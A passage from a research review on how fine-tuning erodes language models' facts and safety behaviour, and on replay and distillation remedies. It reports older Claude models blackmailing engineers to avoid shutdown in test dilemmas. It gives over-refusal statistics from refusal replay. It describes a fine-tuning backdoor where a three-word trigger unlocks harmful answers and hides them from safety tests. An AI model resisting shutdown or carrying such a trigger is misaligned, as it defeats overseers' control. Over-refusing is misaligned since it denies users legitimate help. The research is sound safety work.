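The same knowledge helped very little once training was over. Han and colleagues measured the direction in which the rows of absent tokens had drifted together, then removed some or all of that shared drift from three models. The best setting reversed between 0.7% and 4.6% of the forgetting. Removing all of the drift destroyed much of the new learning, and one model ended up worse at Korean than before it had seen any. Intervening at a checkpoint from the first sixth of the run reversed only 1.7% of the forgetting.

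Their explanation is that the rest of the model had adapted to the drift. By then, the shared direction held part of what the model had learned about Korean, and the smaller, irregular changes in the same rows compensated for the drift and protected the old skills. Deleting those smaller changes made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse.

Abro and Tahir found the reverse, repairing models by deleting the small changes and keeping the large ones. Palit and colleagues also got a different result, restoring most old facts by removing the strongest direction from each matrix. The kind of training may explain the disagreement. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned on English question-answering and reasoning tasks, which use familiar words, and edited matrices throughout the model, while Han and colleagues edited only the rows of tokens that the Korean text never used. A weight edit that works after one kind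 of fine-tuning may therefore fail after another. On-policy distillation doesn't require knowing which part of the weight change did the damage, because it trains the model to correct its outputs, and that training determines how the weights change.

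## What replay does for factual recall

Many of the skills that replay has protected or restored are habits, such as reasoning before answering or keeping to a word limit. Facts may be harder to protect. Every example of a habit changes the model in roughly the same way, so a few examples can be enough. But recalling that Milan is in Italy doesn't help a model recall who wrote a particular novel. If facts are this independent, replay will protect only the facts it covers.

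### How one fact affects another

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat a model's factual knowledge as a memory that pairs a vector for each subject with a vector for its answer. To a first approximation, a training step on subject j with answer a changes the score of any answer y for another subject h by

η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_j · k_h).

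Here η is the learning rate, k_j and k_h are the subjects' vectors, u_y and u_a are the answers' vectors, and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similarly the model represents the two subjects. If the model learns that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, its prediction for Milan's location also shifts towards Greece, because it represents both Bergadena and Milan as cities.

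The same formula should apply to replayed facts. Rehearsing that Milan is in Italy would help the model place other Italian cities, but it would also make the model more likely to place Athens in Italy. Over many facts with different answers, these side effects should largely cancel out. Refusals are all nearly the same answer, so their effects add up, which may help explain how some of the safety repairs discussed later work with only one example.

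However, questions about unrelated facts can still share a format and a way of answering. Palit and colleagues found that fine-tuning can shift all the old facts together, and replaying a few of them might correct the shift for all. Under the hypothesis, replay should therefore help unrehearsed facts when the damage is shared, but not when new facts have interfered with particular old ones.

### Three reasons for a wrong answer

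The fact may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there but the model fails to produce it when asked. Or the model may never have known the answer and now states a guess confidently when it should be unsure.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't access. They show the model the article up to the point where the answer appears and have it either continue the text or answer a question. If more than half of its gradable responses are right on either task, they count the fact as stored. They also ask four questions without the article, two of them reversed (for example, asking which band first played at a club instead of where the band first played). They count the fact as known only if the model usually gets all four right.

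GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. These were finished, undamaged models, so a developer needs to run both tests before and after fine-tuning. Failing the article test doesn't prove that a fact is gone, and brief retraining is a stronger check.

Another method measures the probability the model gives to a sentence stating the fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 20 invented facts one at a time, without replay, by repeating each fact in two fixed formats. At the end, the model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, and about two thirds of its wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. Yet even for facts on which it got every question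 wrong, the sentence stating the fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test whether the model could recover the answers.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured overconfidence by testing small models on invented people absent from the training data. A model with no information about a person should spread its probability evenly over all possible answers. With 200 equally likely birth cities, its loss would be log 200, or 5.3. If it gives 90% to one random city and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss is 7.6. The models became overconfident about these unseen people as soon as they began to learn facts about the people in their training data.

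A multiple-choice test such as MMLU can't separate these failures. It lists the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when asked directly and 74% when the question was reversed, but reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form. MMLU also has no "don't know" option, so it can't show whether the model has started guessing where it used to be unsure. A wrong choice may also be only a formatting error.

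### Which facts post-training loses

In the earlier example, accuracy on 100 four-option questions fell from 80% to 70%, but tracking each question and correcting for guessing, as Harmon and colleagues do, showed 23 answers lost and 13 gained. They also estimate how many answers the model really knew at the start:

(ka − 1)/(k − 1),

where a is the initial accuracy and k the number of options. That gives about 73 questions here, so the model lost nearly a third of what it knew while its score fell by only ten points.

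Harmon and colleagues applied this method to nearly 100 sets of questions, which they grouped into nine categories. They call forgetting moderate when it affects 10% to 20% of questions.

| Training | Forgetting | Where it was worst |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Spread across categories, worse in mathematics models |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate | Culture and general knowledge |
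| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low | High for culture, moderate for general knowledge |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, little data | Low | No clear pattern |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, much data | Mixed | Models trained narrowly on code |

Instruction tuning and reasoning training of base models also brought gains, mostly in mathematics and logic. This fits the idea that individual facts are more fragile than general skills. But some of the lost answers may be suppressed rather than erased. Harmon and colleagues also did not vary replay.

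### Whether rehearsing some facts protects the rest

Suppose a model knows 10,000 facts and would still answer 4,000 of them after fine-tuning without replay. The developer replays 500 of the facts, and the model keeps all of those. Let t be the share of the other facts that would have been lost but that replay saves. The number of correct answers is then

500 + 9,500 × (0.4 + 0.6t).

With no transfer (t = 0), this comes to 4,300 facts, barely better than without replay. With t = 0.5, it comes to 7,150. A test on only the 500 replayed facts would show 100% recall in both cases. Without transfer, the developer would have to replay about 8,300 facts to keep 9,000. Choosing when to review each fact, as spaced-review methods do, would then matter more.

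Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, provide data for estimating t. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model memorise either 2,000 trivia answers it hadn't known or 2,000 pairs of random strings. To test prevention, they replayed a small share of these old items while training the model on new data until it had nearly memorised that too. The scores cover all 2,000 old items, including the replayed ones, so we can get a minimum for t by assuming the model got every replayed item right.

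| Old items | New data | No replay | 1% replayed | 10% replayed | Minimum t at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | School mathematics | 26.4 | 71.0 | 80.3 | 0.70 |
| Random strings | Facts (EntityQuestions) | 17.5 | 37.1 | 33.3 | 0.10 |
| Random strings | Facts (LAMA) | 2.2 | 13.7 | 13.2 | 0.01 |
| Trivia | School mathematics | 57.6 | 66.8 | 93.0 | 0.82 |
| Trivia | Facts (EntityQuestions) | 48.4 | 51.8 | 57.9 | 0.09 |
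| Trivia | Facts (LAMA) | 7.8 | 7.5 | 34.9 | 0.22 |

The random strings make the best test, because no pair can be inferred from another. Yet after the mathematics training, replaying just 20 pairs raised the score from 26% to 71%. The model must have retained most of the other 1,980 pairs, and replay probably preserved its tendency to answer such questions with a stored string. When the new data were also facts, replay protected far fewer of the items that weren't replayed.

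The exact values of t are unreliable. In another set of runs, the trivia score after mathematics training without replay was 9.4% instead of 57.6%. Chen and colleagues also point out that the factual and non-factual datasets differ in other ways, and that one factual dataset, WebQA, did relatively little damage. Still, the difference between mathematics and the two sets of facts in the table is large and matches the prediction.

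Kaplan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They adapted an experiment that Zorik Gekhman and others published in 2024. It found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning and, as they learn them, give more wrong answers about familiar facts. To sort the facts, researchers ask the model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt. A fact is "highly known" if the model consistently answers correctly and "unknown" if it never does.

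Kaplan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other known facts left out of training. Its final accuracy was 99.0% on the known facts in the training data and 78.0% on the left-out facts, down from a peak of 93%. When they trained it on known facts alone, accuracy on the left-out facts stayed at 95.8%. So accuracy fell on the left-out facts even though half the training examples were known facts. There was no run on unknown facts alone, so the results don't show how much the known facts reduced the loss.

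Results from other synthetic experiments are more encouraging. With 20% replay, most of the old facts that Zheng and colleagues' model kept were ones they had not replayed, though Wang and colleagues found that covering more facts still helps. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, replaying biographies reduced how much old knowledge the model eventually lost but did not prevent the rapid initial drop. Replay may therefore look useless if a developer stops the run early.

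### General text and varied examples

General text can protect facts it doesn't contain. Chen and colleagues mixed the new facts with twice as many passages from a public corpus that had almost no overlap with the old trivia. This raised the average score on the old trivia, across four sets of new facts, from 39.8% to 90.6%. After training on LAMA, the score was 90.1%, compared with 34.9% when a tenth of the trivia itself was replayed. The comparison is unequal, because the model saw about 4,000 passages but only 200 replayed facts. Still, the result shows that much of the damage from new facts was also shared, since the model could not have relearned the trivia from the passages.

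The benefit depended on the new data. Chen and colleagues also tested trivia that Llama had known before any fine-tuning. Replaying general text raised the score on this trivia from 16.5% to 55.9% after training on LAMA, but lowered it from 56.6% to 23.4% after training on chat conversations. A developer who replays general text to protect facts therefore has to test it with the actual target data. Mixing in random words instead of text usually made forgetting worse when the new data were facts.

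Changing how the model learns new facts can help it remember earlier ones without any replay. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact, then ten more, using either repeated statements or varied examples such as paraphrases, questions and consequences. The model correctly answered 8% to 9% of the questions about the first fact when the ten later facts came as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% when they came as varied examples. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference.

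Varied questions may keep the model from answering everything with the newest fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) supports this idea with controlled experiments in which a model learned a fact through one form of request, learned other forms separately, and reused them across facts. But the repeated statements in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment also changed the weights more, which could explain part of the difference. Even with varied examples, scores on a small set of general tests fell from 81% to 62% after 20 facts.

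### Learning new facts with fewer false answers

Kaplan and colleagues had more success with distillation. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy, and then trained the model on both known and unknown facts, with a KL penalty to keep its predictions close to the copy's. Accuracy on known facts left out of training fell by about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 without the penalty. The penalty reduced the share of new facts the model learned by less than 1.5 points.

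This is another prevention result, and it combines distillation with a lot of replay, because half the training examples were facts the model already knew. The replay might explain why the distillation penalty worked so much better than the one Shi and colleagues applied only to new answers. But distillation also helped in a more ordinary run on 15,000 instruction examples, where accuracy on old facts ended at 85.2% with it and 79.5% without.

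If the new facts don't matter, a developer can keep the model from learning nearly all of them by training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. A model trained this way retained 93.1% of the facts that it already knew and that were left out of the training data. It learned to answer in the required format but picked up only 1% of the new facts.

To find out why accuracy on old facts fell, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places were in real countries. A million places with city-like names lowered accuracy on real cities by 39 points. A million places with random identifiers for names lowered it by at most 4 points, even though the model learned them all. With 10,000 places, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more city-like. A lack of storage alone would not produce this pattern, so the main cause here was interference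 between similar subjects. This suggests that replaying the old facts most similar to the new ones might help, but they didn't test that.

### A teacher that is unsure of the facts

He, Yen and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* that distillation can also slow factual learning. They gave a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, another 60 billion tokens of mid-training. They also trained some versions to match the predictions of a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with equal weight on the KL loss and the next-token loss.

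| Mid-training | School mathematics | MMLU | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss only | 40.4 | 43.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 8.7 |
| With KL loss | 57.8 | 49.5 | 53.9 | 24.7 | 8.4 |
| With reverse KL loss | 62.1 | 50.1 | 53.1 | 24.1 | 8.4 |
| Switch Distillation | 69.7 | 51.6 | 54.9 | 24.6 | 8.4 |

The last three columns show scores on open questions, for which the model has to produce the answer itself. Ordinary distillation raised MMLU by 5.9 points but lowered TriviaQA by 2.8, so a developer who watched only MMLU would conclude the model's knowledge had improved. The lower scores are relative to ordinary mid-training, so they mean the model gained less recall, not necessarily that it forgot facts it had known.

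The cause seems to be that the teacher is less certain about facts than about mathematics. If the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 5% and the student gives it 1%, the next-token loss alone pulls the student towards 100%, a gap of 99 percentage points. Giving the teacher's prediction equal weight lowers the target to 52.5%, so the gap shrinks to 51.5 points and the pull is about half as strong. He and colleagues measured roughly this halving on the facts the teacher was least certain about, which were also the facts the student still had to learn. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most certain and 5% in the fifth where it was least certain.

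The remedy, Switch Distillation, uses the teacher only for the 20% of tokens on which it is most certain and the next-token loss for the rest. With it, the average over the three recall tests was 29.3%, against 30.3% without a teacher. After identical post-training, the Switch Distillation model was slightly ahead on recall, with 53.6% on TriviaQA against 53.3%. Ordinary distillation had nearly caught up on the average too, so the drop in recall from distillation was small and mostly temporary.

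The risk is smaller for replay, where the teacher is usually the model's own earlier version. The developer wants to keep that version's predictions on old facts, including their uncertainty. But its predictions on the new facts are uncertain by definition, so a KL penalty on the target data weakens the training signal for those facts in the same way. Kaplan and colleagues' model learned them almost as well anyway, probably because it was trained on each one many times. If training makes only one pass through the new data, applying the KL loss to the replayed text and the next-token loss to the new facts would be safer.

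## Replaying safety examples during fine-tuning

Refusing harmful requests is a habit, so a small amount of replay might be enough to protect it. But a model that keeps training on refusals while it learns a new task may start refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. Tests of replayed safety data therefore need to measure over-refusal as well as the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Papers often call this rate the attack success rate. Nearly all the replay experiments below test prevention rather than repair.

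### How harmless data weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models for one epoch on public collections of ordinary instructions, then gave each model 330 requests of kinds that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage that received a 5.

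| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | 0 | 18.8 |

The starting figures for the same model differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

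Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but extra epochs did not always add to it. The damaged models were also consistently more likely to comply with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other requests, so a model can look safe on average and still have a serious weakness in one category.

A month earlier, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had published a possible remedy in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples with 20,000 general instructions while fine-tuning LLaMA, a base model, into an assistant. The examples paired harmful requests with safe answers, mostly refusals, written by GPT-3.5. A few hundred of them, about 3% of the data, made the model much safer and barely affected its scores on standard benchmarks. When the data included too many safety examples, the model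 also refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds.

LLaMA had no earlier safety training to forget, so these examples taught it new behavior rather than replaying earlier training. Qi and colleagues also tried them on GPT-3.5, which had been trained for safety. When they mixed 250, 500 or 1,000 of the examples with Alpaca, the share of highly harmful answers was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, compared with 31.8% without them. At best, the safety examples prevented a little under half of the damage, and using 1,000 instead of 500 didn't help. Qi and colleagues point out that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make the model safe, and that training on a set of written refusals may not achieve the same result.

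### Supplied refusals and original outputs

Like other replayed text, a safety example can supply an answer for the model to learn, or only a context in which the model should keep its old predictions. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested these two uses separately in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*.

They fine-tuned two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. For each task, they trained a LoRA adapter and merged it into the model before starting the next task. They ran all six possible task orders without replay.

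Each task had 5,000 examples. In the replay runs, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed the same 500 safety examples into each task's data, a replay share of 9%. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. All came from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, so this was proxy replay. The researchers kept only harmful requests that the original model already refused and harmless ones that it answered.

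The training loss has three terms:

L = L_task + β L_answers + α L_outputs.

L_task is the next-token loss on the new task, and L_answers is the next-token loss on the dataset's answers to the safety examples. L_outputs compares the model's token scores, called logits, with the original model's on the same text. It is the average of

[z_new(v) − z_old(v)]²

over every token v in the vocabulary and every position in the answer. This is a form of distillation, like the KL loss, but slightly stricter. Raising all the scores by the same amount increases this loss even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

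With β = 1 and α = 0, the model trains on the supplied answers. With β = 0 and α = 1, it only matches the original outputs. With both set to 1, it does both. The table gives percentages averaged over three of the six orders. The harmful requests are 240 direct requests from HarmBench, with no tricks to get around a refusal. The harmless requests that resemble harmful ones come from XSTest and the hardest part of OR-Bench.

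| Model and replay | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench, hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Supplied answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Original outputs | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama before fine-tuning | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
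| Supplied answers | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Original outputs | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

After training on supplied answers, Mistral answered almost no harmful requests, but it also refused two thirds of the hard harmless ones. Training it to match the original model's outputs prevented the damage from fine-tuning and raised over-refusal much less. But it still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, because the original Mistral had answered about half.

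Llama, by contrast, initially answered few harmful requests but refused 72.4% of the hard harmless ones. Fine-tuning without replay led it to answer more of both kinds, so it became less safe but over-refused less. Matching the original outputs undid both changes. Over-refusal on the hard test had little room to rise, so the increase caused by supplied answers is easier to see on XSTest, where the refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9%.

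Without replay, harmful compliance rose in every task order, but the final rate depended heavily on the order, ranging from 57.9% to 76.2% for Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% for Llama. It was highest when the science questions came last. Llama's rate rose only to 10.4% after it learned the science questions as its first task, but averaged 47.7% after it learned them as its last. A firm that checks each dataset separately on the original model could therefore miss damage that appears only when the model is trained on several datasets in sequence. The combined loss was the only replay method tested in all six orders. It reduced the average rate from 68.7% to 7.4% for Mistral and from 33.5% to 1.1% for Llama.

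None of this shows up in the task scores. Mistral's average coding score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, and the other tasks also changed little. A firm that tested only its own tasks would conclude that replaying refusals had no drawbacks.

Whether the added safety justifies the extra refusals depends on who uses the model. Suppose 1,000 requests include one harmful request and 20 harmless ones as difficult as those in OR-Bench. Mistral without replay would answer the harmful request 70% of the time and refuse about one of the 20 harmless ones. With replay using supplied answers, it would almost never answer the harmful request, but it would refuse 13 of the 20. That could be a good trade if the harmful request concerned a biological weapon, but a bad one if it asked for an insulting poem.

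The difference between the two signals is unlikely to be chance. For one task order, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the runs with three random seeds and got similar results. They also found a weaker version of the pattern in one task order with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. But automated judges scored all the answers, and the study did not include determined attempts to get around the refusals.

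### Keeping old behaviour and making a model safer

One of these two signals restores the original model's behaviour, whether good or bad, and the other pushes the model towards behaviour that somebody has chosen.

Suppose the original model refused a certain kind of request 60% of the time, and fine-tuning has lowered this to 30%. Under the KL loss, the gradient for the refusal score (current probability minus target) is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and it reaches zero once the model again refuses 60% of the time. Under the next-token loss, if the supplied answer is a refusal, the gradient is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. It is still −0.4 at 60%, so training keeps pushing the refusal rate towards 100%. With both losses weighted equally, the gradients cancel at 80%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used squared error instead of KL divergence, so their balance point would differ, but their combined runs also mostly ended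 between the runs that used each loss alone.

The choice of replayed requests adds to the effect. The original Mistral already refused every harmful request in the replay set but answered half of those in HarmBench, so training it to match its old outputs did not teach it to refuse anything new. Training on the refusals made it refuse more firmly, and because most refusals are alike, it also refused more of the other requests, harmful and harmless.

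A developer who is satisfied with a model's safety should try to preserve its outputs. Otherwise, the model needs more safety training, and the developer should test the result as a new model. Papers often describe both approaches as preserving safety, which makes their results look more comparable than they are.

More harmless examples in the replay set can reduce over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this on Mistral in two of the task orders, using the combined loss and replacing the mix of 350 harmful and 150 harmless requests with 250 of each. Refusals on the hard OR-Bench requests fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other. Harmful compliance rose from 8.3% to 13.8% in the first order and from 6.7% to 7.9% in the second.

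The style of the harmless examples may matter as well as their number. The harmful requests in the replay set were plain, while the harmless ones came from a part of WildJailbreak that imitates elaborate attempts to trick a model. The replay set therefore had few plain, harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is the kind used in the over-refusal tests. Adding more of them might reduce over-refusal, but the study didn't test this.

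Earlier work had found a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal states on harmful and harmless requests. If this direction changes little during training, the model may still behave as it used to, but developers can't rely on the direction instead of testing the model's answers for safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far the direction turned during training. In Mistral, its cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.72 after training on supplied answers and 0.74 after fine-tuning without replay, yet those models answered 1.0% and 69.6% of the harmful requests, respectively.

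### When the original model is already safe

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) report much better results from matching old outputs in *Unforgotten Safety*. They did their own safety training on Llama-2-7B, a base model, using 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 school mathematics problems while replaying 250 of the safety examples. In another version, a tenth of the user's data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers.

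The table compares three of their methods with ordinary fine-tuning. Dark Experience Replay matches the original logits on the stored safety examples, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did. A-GEM never trains on the stored examples directly. It computes the gradient s of the loss on them and compares it with the gradient g of the loss on the user's data. If g · s is negative, so that the step would raise the safety loss, it replaces g with

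g − (g · s / |s|²) s,

which removes the part of g that opposes s. Learning without Forgetting uses no safety examples, and instead keeps the model's internal states on the user's data close to those of the original.

| Method | Harmful requests answered, harmless data | Maths score, harmless data | Harmful requests answered, 10% harmful data | Over-refusal, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
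| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 76.7 | 1.3 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 14.4 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 16.6 | – |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

Dark Experience Replay left harmful compliance at 0.5% in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, while the equivalent runs on Mistral ended at 46.7%. Most of this difference comes from the starting models. Alssum and colleagues' model had just been trained to refuse harmful requests, so its old outputs were worth preserving. They also replayed original data from that training rather than a proxy.

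A-GEM worked well on harmless data but much less well when some of the user's data was harmful. Learning without Forgetting had low over-refusal, but when harmful examples made up 20% of the data, its harmful-compliance rate rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for Dark Experience Replay. This is probably because the method only constrains the model on the user's own data and includes no examples of refusals.

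The over-refusal figures cover only the runs with harmful data and don't include the model before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the 14.4% came from replay and how much from the original safety training.

Very little safety data was enough in this setting. With 10% harmful data, Dark Experience Replay ended at 2.3% harmful compliance with 250 safety examples, 2.4% with 150 and 3.5% with 50. Fifty is 1% of the number of examples the user supplied. The result fits the idea that replaying some refusals helps preserve others, which is not true of separate facts.

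A malicious user can also use safety examples to conceal damage. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples whose requests all ended in the same three odd words, together with 100 ordinary refusals. The model then gave highly harmful answers to 63.3% of requests that ended in those words but only 4.2% of requests without them, so a standard safety test would have missed the damage.

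### Safety examples that the model writes itself

Since the original safety data is rarely available, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model write a substitute before fine-tuning begins:

1. Tell the model that it refused a request on one of 38 topics, such as theft or hate speech, and ask it to repeat that request. Write the first few words of its reply, so that it continues with the request itself. Collect 512 requests for each topic.
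2. Remove requests that are unusually easy or hard to predict, near-duplicates, and requests that have drifted off the topic.
3. Have the model answer the remaining requests in the normal way.
4. Check the answers with WildGuard, a separate model that detects unsafe ones. For each unsafe answer, repeat the request with a note that it is harmful and should be refused, and keep the new answer instead.
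5. Mix the requests and answers with the target data. About half should be the difficult cases from step 4, if there are enough of them.

The procedure takes about 13 minutes on one GPU, and the developer can reuse the data for other tasks.

Fang and colleagues describe the gap between the original safety data and the generated data as a sum of two KL divergences:

D(original data, generated data) = D(original requests, generated requests) + average D(original answers, model's answers).

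Generated data can therefore fall short because its requests or its answers differ from those in the original training data. This could be checked only on OLMo 2, whose training data is public. The generated data was closer to the original than three public safety datasets were, but it was far from a copy. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, its requests scored 0.46 and its answers 0.65, compared with averages of 0.29 and 0.24 for the public datasets.

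To test prevention, they fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five tasks in mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. Safety data replaced 10% of the training examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over four safety tests. Results after fine-tuning are also averaged over the five tasks.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No replay | BeaverTails | Aegis | Self-generated, with rewriting |
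|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 14.01 | 2.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | 3.73 | 6.28 | 31.60 | 3.62 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39 | 16.41 | 42.21 | 11.78 | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 37.25 | 45.54 | 43.42 | 12.81 | 13.68 |

Fang and colleagues removed every answer labelled unsafe from two public safety datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis, but replaying BeaverTails still made Llama give harmful answers five times as often as it did without replay. They blame low-quality examples. The data may also have taught the models to engage with dangerous questions, because an answer can be labelled safe without being a refusal. Developers shouldn't assume that a dataset will protect a model just because it is described as safety data.

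Llama's rate of 0.58% is well below the 3.73% it started with, so the method made the model safer than it was originally. Almost all of the improvement came from rewriting unsafe answers as refusals. When Fang and colleagues replayed Llama's own requests and answers unchanged, which is self-generated replay in the strict sense, the rate was 5.91%, hardly better than without replay. Removing the unsafe answers lowered it only to 4.99%. On OLMo 2, which was already very safe, the unchanged data, the rewritten data and the original safety data all worked about equally well.

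Fang and colleagues don't measure over-refusal, which is a serious gap. WildGuard flagged one answer in which Llama agreed to describe a murder scene vividly for a crime novel. Many people would consider that request reasonable, but the method turns it into an example of something to refuse. Given the results on Mistral and Llama with supplied answers, it would be surprising if this training had no effect on how models respond to harmless requests.

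Accuracy on the new tasks usually changed by less than a percentage point, but on a test of pronouns, Mistral's average fell from 82.4% to 73.1% and its results varied a lot between runs. These tests wouldn't reveal over-refusal.

More safety data did not always make the model safer. On one safety test after mathematics training, Llama gave 0.86% harmful answers with a 10% share of safety data and 8.07% with a 30% share. Fang and colleagues suspect that the extra data added noise. Difficult cases may also have run out, because unsafe answers usually made up less than a tenth of the generated data. Rewritten refusals would then have made up a smaller proportion of the safety examples at the 30% share.

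### Harm that general safety data doesn't cover

All of these tests use requests that are harmful in themselves. But a model can also give bad advice in reply to an innocent question, and refusals offer little protection against that. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning on good advice can make a model give bad advice, if the training advice is good only in its own context.

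For example, it is usually right to tell a researcher to keep experimental data so that others can check it, but it may be wrong to tell the maker of a phone app to keep its users' personal data. Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and answers about keeping research data, then asked them about keeping users' personal data. They repeated the experiment by training on choosing animals by sex for breeding and testing on fairness between men and women, and by training on factual descriptions of dangerous acts and testing on advice about physical safety. Another model scored how misaligned each answer was.

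The share of misaligned answers about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, depending on the model. For gender equality, it rose from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Scores on three general alignment tests barely changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have released the models.

They then tried the usual remedy on the privacy task, mixing in 500 to 4,000 examples from a general safety dataset and, separately, the 2,483 examples that Bianchi and colleagues had released. Neither dataset reliably reduced misalignment, which remained high even with 4,000 safety examples, four times the number of target examples.

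Targeted examples worked far better. Including 50 good answers to questions about users' privacy, less than 5% of the data, returned the rate to about its original level. These examples came from the same generated collection as the test questions, so they were an unusually close match. The developer also has to know beforehand which context is at risk, which is much harder with a firm's real data than in an experiment designed around one context.

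The explanation resembles the one for interference between similar facts. Bakman and colleagues found that the models represented the training and test questions similarly before fine-tuning, so the same weight changes moved both in the same direction. When they made these representations less similar during training, misalignment fell substantially in most cases, though the models also learned the training data slightly less well. The models presumably represent general safety questions differently, which would explain why replaying them does little to correct the shift.

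The effect can also occur with data that wasn't built to produce it. Bakman and colleagues selected 391 examples from Dolly in which the right answer is a choice between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on these made models more likely to choose between groups of people, for instance when asked which kinds of job applicant to avoid. The increase was larger than after training on 391 random examples from Dolly.

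### Alignment data that carries over to new situations

Nobody can list every context in advance, so developers need alignment examples that also affect a model's behavior in situations the examples don't describe. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for such examples using older Claude models. In fictional dilemmas, some of these models had taken seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down.

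Training on good behaviour in similar dilemmas improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better. It cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the dilemmas were the users' rather than an AI's. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why) and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

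Explaining the reasons for a good response seems important. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, training on good responses to the dilemmas lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of the advice data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of data resembling the test.

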